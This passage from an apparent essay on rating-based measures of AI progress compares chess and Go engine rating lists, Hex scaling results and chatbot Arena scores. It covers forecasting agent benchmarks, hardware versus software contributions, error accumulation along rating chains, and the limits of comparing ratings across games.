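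New machines produced part of the 2008 jump. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) points out that SSDF doubled its processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to 64-bit software just as the program Deep Rybka 3 arrived. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Subtracting those points leaves a jump of 183, about two years ahead of the trend. CCRL and a third list, CEGT, also jumped around then without changing their hardware, so software accounted for much of the improvement.

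The flat years that followed show that a short stretch of such a graph reveals little. The leader's rating fell three years in a row, from 3238 to 3216, although the best available play could not have got worse while the older programs still existed. At the start of 2012, all of CEGT's top engines dropped by around 200 points, which Grace attributes to a change of method. In 2013 Grace saw no progress in the ratings since Deep Rybka 3, but the top rating on the Swedish list then rose by 332 points in seven years.

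Grace puts the gain in chess at about 50 points a year over four decades. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. Their series uses games against people up to 2006 and computer championships after that. It also includes supercomputers such as Deep Blue, whereas SSDF tested machines its members could keep at home. Home machines started behind supercomputers and caught up, so SSDF's ratings would rise faster even if both scales were accurate. For Go programs, Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 84 points a year since the 1970s.

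Arena's record is shorter and has more breaks. The investor Tomasz Tunguz noted a leading score of 1287 in July, apparently of 2024, and 1339 four months later. An Arena list from some time after June 2026 ranked Claude Fable 5 first at 1506, and on 22 November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527. If the first score is from 2024, the leading score rose 240 points in 28 months, or about 100 a year. During those months Arena began adjusting for style, reweighted its battles and added votes from direct chats, so part of the rise may come from these changes. Vicuna's score of 1169 from May 2023 isn't comparable with these scores, because LMSYS calculated it by a different method and hadn't yet fixed the level of the scale.

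Chen and colleagues' data end before these changes. In their data, an average model from August 2024 has an expected score of 78 percent against one from May 2023, which corresponds to a gain of 220 points in 15 months, or 176 a year. This rate describes the typical model in a battle, so it rises when a site drops its weak models as well as when the best ones improve.

### Forecasts that pass through a rating

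Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used Arena ratings to predict how well AI agents would do practical work. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the leading models by release date, and then an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

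One study tested six methods of predicting benchmark scores on 38 models, each time fitting to older models and predicting newer ones. For leading models, predicting the rating from the date and then the score from the rating gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. Using a summary of several benchmark scores instead of the rating gave an error of 8.2, but those scores were not available for every leading model. Predicting the rating from training computation instead of the date gave the largest error of the six methods, 19.7. All of these errors are imprecise because few models are ever in the lead.

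Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 leading agents would solve 54 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a simple setup and 87 percent with the best known setups. They thought these forecasts might be too low, because most of their data came from models that did not spend extra computation on reasoning.

The method works whatever the size of a rating point. If every gap on Arena were 20 percent wider, c would rise by 20 percent, e would fall by a sixth, and the forecast would stay the same. But if gaps widen or shrink over time, the S-curve mixes old and new models whose points mean different things. Pimpale and colleagues also warn that their predicted ratings are relative to the models of early 2025. If their line predicts 1500 for a later date, Arena might show a very different rating when that date arrives.

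The S-curve also shows why equal rating gains can have unequal practical effects. With the simple setup, the forecast rises from 54 percent in January 2026 to 90 percent two years later. Another two years on the same line would add the same number of rating points but raise the benchmark score by less than 9 percentage points, because few unsolved problems would remain.

### What 100 points cost in computing power

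One way to compare gains is by the extra computing power that would have produced them. A match between a program and a copy of itself with more thinking time or a faster machine measures this directly.

Grace reports that Belle, a 1970s chess machine, gained around 200 points in such tests for each extra level of search. Each extra level required about six times the speed, so the gain was about 77 points per doubling of speed. Gains were smaller above a rating of 2000. The table converts several such results into the extra computing needed to gain 100 points.

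| Programs | Measured gain | Extra computing for 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3 (chess), from 2,000 to 4,000 positions a move | 303 per doubling | 1.3 times |
| Hex programs, computing used in training | 500 per tenfold | 1.6 times |
| MoGo (Go), 2008 | about 100 per doubling | 2 times |
| Houdini 3, from 2 to 4 million positions a move | 79 per doubling | 2.4 times |
| Belle, below 2000 points | 200 per sixfold | 2.4 times |
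| Go programs since 1990 | 246 per tenfold | 2.5 times |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 per tenfold | 2.6 times |
| Stockfish 8, after about ten doublings | about 30 per doubling | 10 times |

The same 100 points can therefore take a quarter more computing or ten times as much. In a forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass says that doubling the speed used to add about 70 points in chess and now adds almost none for the top engines. Some of this decline is compression, since two nearly perfect players mostly draw. Whatever the cause, a developer who wants another 100 points from faster hardware needs far more of it than in 1980.

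In the Bradley–Terry model, if a rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, strength is proportional to computing power raised to a fixed exponent. That exponent is the rating gain per tenfold increase in computing power, divided by 400. For chess, a gain of 242 points gives an exponent of 0.6, so ten times the computing power goes with four times the strength. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found such power laws for the board games Connect Four and Pentago. They remark that earlier researchers had overlooked them because a power law in strength appears as a logarithmic relationship in Elo ratings.

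The figure for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, comes from Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and found that ratings rose by 500 points per tenfold increase in computing power on every board size. He compares this with a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 120 points. The slope for Hex is a little steeper, at 150 points per doubling, and Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

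His figure is also for training, while most of the others are for play. On the 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search during the game. At that rate, 500 points per tenfold increase in training correspond to about 425 per tenfold increase in search, which is still well above the figures for chess and Go.

A rating can therefore rise in a straight line while the computing power behind it grows exponentially. This is the main conclusion of Thompson and colleagues, who found that the computing power used in chess grew by 38 percent a year. Grace cautions more generally that progress that slows down by one measure is always speeding up by some other. As a chess program's speed repeatedly doubles, its rating rises linearly while the number of positions it examines rises exponentially, and neither measure is the true one.

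### Separating hardware from software

Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in chess strength and 49 percent in Go. These percentages measure how closely strength tracked computing power, not how much of the progress hardware produced. Computers got faster while programmers' ideas improved, so a regression on computing power also attributes to it some of the gains from better ideas. In Go, computing power doubled every year, which at 246 points per tenfold increase corresponds to a gain of 74 points a year. That is nearly nine-tenths of the average annual gain of 84, though the two rates cover somewhat different periods. Computing power still explains only 49 percent of the variation because programs with similar computing power differed a lot in strength.

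Thompson and colleagues defend the causal interpretation by citing experiments in which more computing power improved results. Those experiments show that hardware helps, but measuring how much it helps requires running the same program at several speeds. Grace used such tests and attributed roughly half of the progress in chess to hardware, but called the estimates very noisy.

A later test compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that a good home processor became about eight times faster at running chess engines in those years. Eight times the computing power raised the 2013 version's rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the developers' own tests of new versions against old, where playing related engines against each other again inflated the difference. The post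 divides 189 by each of these gaps and concludes that computing power explains 30 to 50 percent of progress.

That share is probably too high. CCRL adjusts thinking time to the hardware, so its 379 points measure the gain from software alone. The total gain over the eight years is closer to 379 plus 189, which makes hardware's share a third. If the software gain is instead the developers' 631 points, hardware's share is 23 percent. The same experiment also allows an estimate without ratings. The old version needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the new one, so software progress was worth five doublings of computing. Hardware contributed three, which makes its share three-eighths. All of these estimates rely on games of 30 seconds or less, and hardware's share could differ at tournament speed.

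Other comparisons also suggest that software accounts for a large part of the gains. Regan mentions an experiment in which a modern engine on a smartphone thoroughly beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times faster. At 60 points per doubling, the faster hardware was worth about 340 points, so a decade of software progress must have been worth more than that. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes a test that slowed Stockfish 8 step by step and estimated its rating at each speed. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at about the speed of a 486 home computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him using special-purpose chips.

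However, the result of such a test depends on the machine used. The neural-network program Leela Chess Zero ran poorly on slow processors, and at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium it needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 points. It later led the Swedish list when run on modern graphics processors. The best software of 2023 might have played worse on a 1995 computer than an older program would have, so the software gain since 1995 has no single value in rating points.

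### Errors along a chain of opponents

Most systems from different decades have never been compared directly, so their rating gap is estimated through a chain of systems in between. Suppose five matches link a program from 1990 to one from 2020, and each gives a rating gap with a standard error of 15 points. Random errors partly cancel, so the standard error for the whole chain is 15 × √5, or about 34 points.

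A consistent error adds up in full across the chain. If the true gap at each of five links is 300 points but every match shows 330, the chain totals 1,650 points instead of 1,500. Playing four times as many games halves the random error to 17 points but doesn't reduce the 150-point overstatement. Shorter links don't reduce it either, because fifty links of 30 points, each overstated by a tenth, add the same 150 points.

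Long rating histories therefore look more certain than they are, because the published margins of error cover only random error. A 10 percent stretch of the Swedish scale would account for 177 of its 1,942 points, or more than three years of progress at the average pace. Sonas's comparison with human opponents, described earlier, suggested a larger stretch. Arena's leaders have gained only 240 points since July 2024, so the same stretch would matter much less there, and the changes in rules and voters matter more.

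Matches that skip a link can expose the error. Two links of 330 points add up to a predicted gap of 660, and a direct match should show that the true gap is 600. But the weaker program scores only 3 percent in that match, so it takes about 4,000 games for the difference to clearly exceed the combined statistical error. In a direct match across all five links, the weaker program would score about one point in 5,600 games.

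The easiest safeguard is to include some of the same programs in both periods. When SSDF bought faster computers, it kept the list continuous by playing games between the old machines and the new. Some programs also ran on both. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, Arasan 23.4 has 3524 points on the newest machines and 3439 on the previous generation, so the faster hardware added about 85 points to its rating, give or take about 30. Using ten such programs instead of one would cut the random error of the link to about a third. Like a set of several anchors, they would also show whether the rating scale had stretched, but only over the range of ratings they cover.

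### Rematches between eras

Playing an old program directly against a new one avoids the chain, but the old program usually loses every game. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a test in which Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish on a modern computer.

The post gives list ratings of 2415 for Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium and 3544 for Stockfish 13, a gap of 1,129 points, and an expected rate of one draw in 2,199 games. The ordinary formula gives about one in 330, or three draws in the match. At that rate, Stockfish would have about a one in twenty chance of winning every game. The chance should have been even lower in this match because Rebel ran on a much faster machine than the Pentium. Either the list understated the gap or the formula is inaccurate for gaps this large.

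Another, simpler possibility is that Rebel's 2415 dates from before SSDF corrected its ratings in 2000. The later Rebel 8, on the same kind of Pentium, led the corrected series at the end of 1996 with only 2337. If the 2415 is uncorrected, the post subtracted a rating on one scale from a rating on another, and the gap on the corrected scale was over 1,200 points. The match doesn't show whether this is right, because a clean sweep sets only a lower limit on the gap, here about 1,000 points.

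Old programs are also awkward to run. Fritz, perhaps the obvious choice for testing 1997 software, had no standard interface before its 2001 version. Rebel ran through an adaptor, would have lost on time without an extra second of slack, and took its memory settings from a separate file. An old program could lose many points because of a careless setup, and the loss would be mistaken for progress in the new one.

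The usual remedy is to handicap the stronger program until the score is close to even, when 100 games can be enough for a useful estimate. The result is a ratio of computing power, such as the factor of 32 between the two versions of Stockfish, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. This ratio measures something slightly different from the rating gap. For many purposes it is the better measure, because it doesn't require an assumption about the Elo curve at a gap of 1,000 points.

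### Judging the moves instead of the results

Another way to avoid relying on the chain is to rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their results, as Regan and Haworth do. An engine first evaluates essentially every legal move in a position. A statistical model, trained on thousands of games by people rated from 1600 to 2700, then estimates how likely a player of each strength is to choose each move. The player's move-quality rating is the one that best fits the moves they played. Regan leaves out the first eight moves, which players often know by heart, and positions in which one side is far ahead.

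The same engine can thus evaluate games from every decade, and each game provides dozens of moves to analyze instead of one result. Regan applied the method to machines from 1978 to 2015, using Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves. The margins are two standard errors.

| Year | Machine | Opponents | Move-quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | David Levy | 2120 ± 490 |
| 1983 | Belle | US Open | 2180 ± 300 |
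| 1988 | Deep Thought | Long Beach tournament | 2780 ± 230 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 2850 ± 190 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 3160 ± 115 |
| 2015 | Jonny | World computer championship | 2970 ± 110 |

Between 1978 and 1997 the ratings rise by 730 points, or 38 a year, almost exactly the pace Thompson and colleagues found. The margin of error is 28 points a year either way, so the closeness of the match is luck. The table does support the rough level of the early machines, and Regan concludes that early estimates of their strength were basically right.

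The method breaks down after 2005. Taken literally, its figures would mean that the champions got worse in a decade when the top rating on the Swedish list rose by 526 points. Regan expects the ratings to lose resolution somewhere below 3100 and says they measure similarity to Rybka 3. A program may lose credit for finding a better move than Rybka would have played.

Accuracy also depends on the opposition. In 1989 the machine HiTech got 3085 against an elderly grandmaster and 2445 at the world championship. The 640-point gap exceeds the combined margin of error of 426. Some of the gap is chance, because these two results are among the most extreme in Regan's list, but it is also easier to play accurately in less difficult positions.

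The method still has an advantage over game results, because a stronger engine can re-evaluate all the recorded moves, from 1978 to the present, and raise the ceiling for every year at once. Regan was already preparing versions that used Komodo and Stockfish.

### Points from different games and lists

Even within chess, comparing ratings from separate pools is risky. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* says machines overtook people in 2006, when Rybka's rating of 2902 on the Swedish SSDF list passed Kasparov's record FIDE rating of 2851. That date depends on the 100-point cut SSDF made to its ratings in 2000. Without the cut, the list's top program would have passed 2851 in 2002, and if the cut had been 50 points, it would have done so in 2005. Matches suggest a similar range. Machines drew with Kramnik in 2002 and twice with Kasparov in 2003, then beat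 Adams in 2005 and Kramnik in 2006.

No match could link the rating lists for chess, Go and chatbots, even in principle. The lists share only the formula that turns a rating gap into an expected score, and the size of a gap depends partly on how much luck one contest involves. Suppose a player wins 64 percent of games against a rival, with no draws, which gives a lead of 100 points. If the organisers rate best-of-three matches instead of single games, the same player wins 70 percent of them and leads by 151 points, though neither player's skill has changed. With best-of-seven matches, the lead is 223 points. A long game in which small advantages add up behaves a little like a longer match. Regan notes that Go games last over a hundred moves for each player, with a very fine line between winning and losing, and he expects Go ratings to have more room at the top than chess ratings.

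The rating gap between random and perfect play depends partly on the game. Jones could measure this gap in Hex because a perfect player exists for boards up to 9×9. His fitted equation puts perfect play 240 points above random play on a 3×3 board and 1,860 points above it on a 9×9 board. (His text gives an increase of 500 points per board size, but the equation gives 270.) A gain of 240 points therefore covers the whole distance from random to perfect play on the 3×3 board, but only about an eighth of it on the 9×9 board.

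The slopes for chess and Go are nearly equal, at 242 and 246 points per tenfold increase in computing, but this does not establish that a point means the same in both games. Thompson and colleagues took their chess ratings from results, but derived their Go ratings from players' ranks and handicap stones, using a conversion table from the European Go Federation. A different table would have given a different Go slope for the same programs.

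Chatbot ratings are even harder to compare with chess or Go ratings, because the randomness in a vote comes from the voter's taste and the choice of prompt. Arena's leaders have gained about 100 points a year, compared with 84 for Go programs and 54 for the leading chess engines on the Swedish list, but this doesn't mean chatbots have improved twice as fast as chess engines did. If Arena asked three visitors to judge every pair of answers and counted the majority, its rating gaps would widen and its leaders would appear to improve faster, even though the models were the same.
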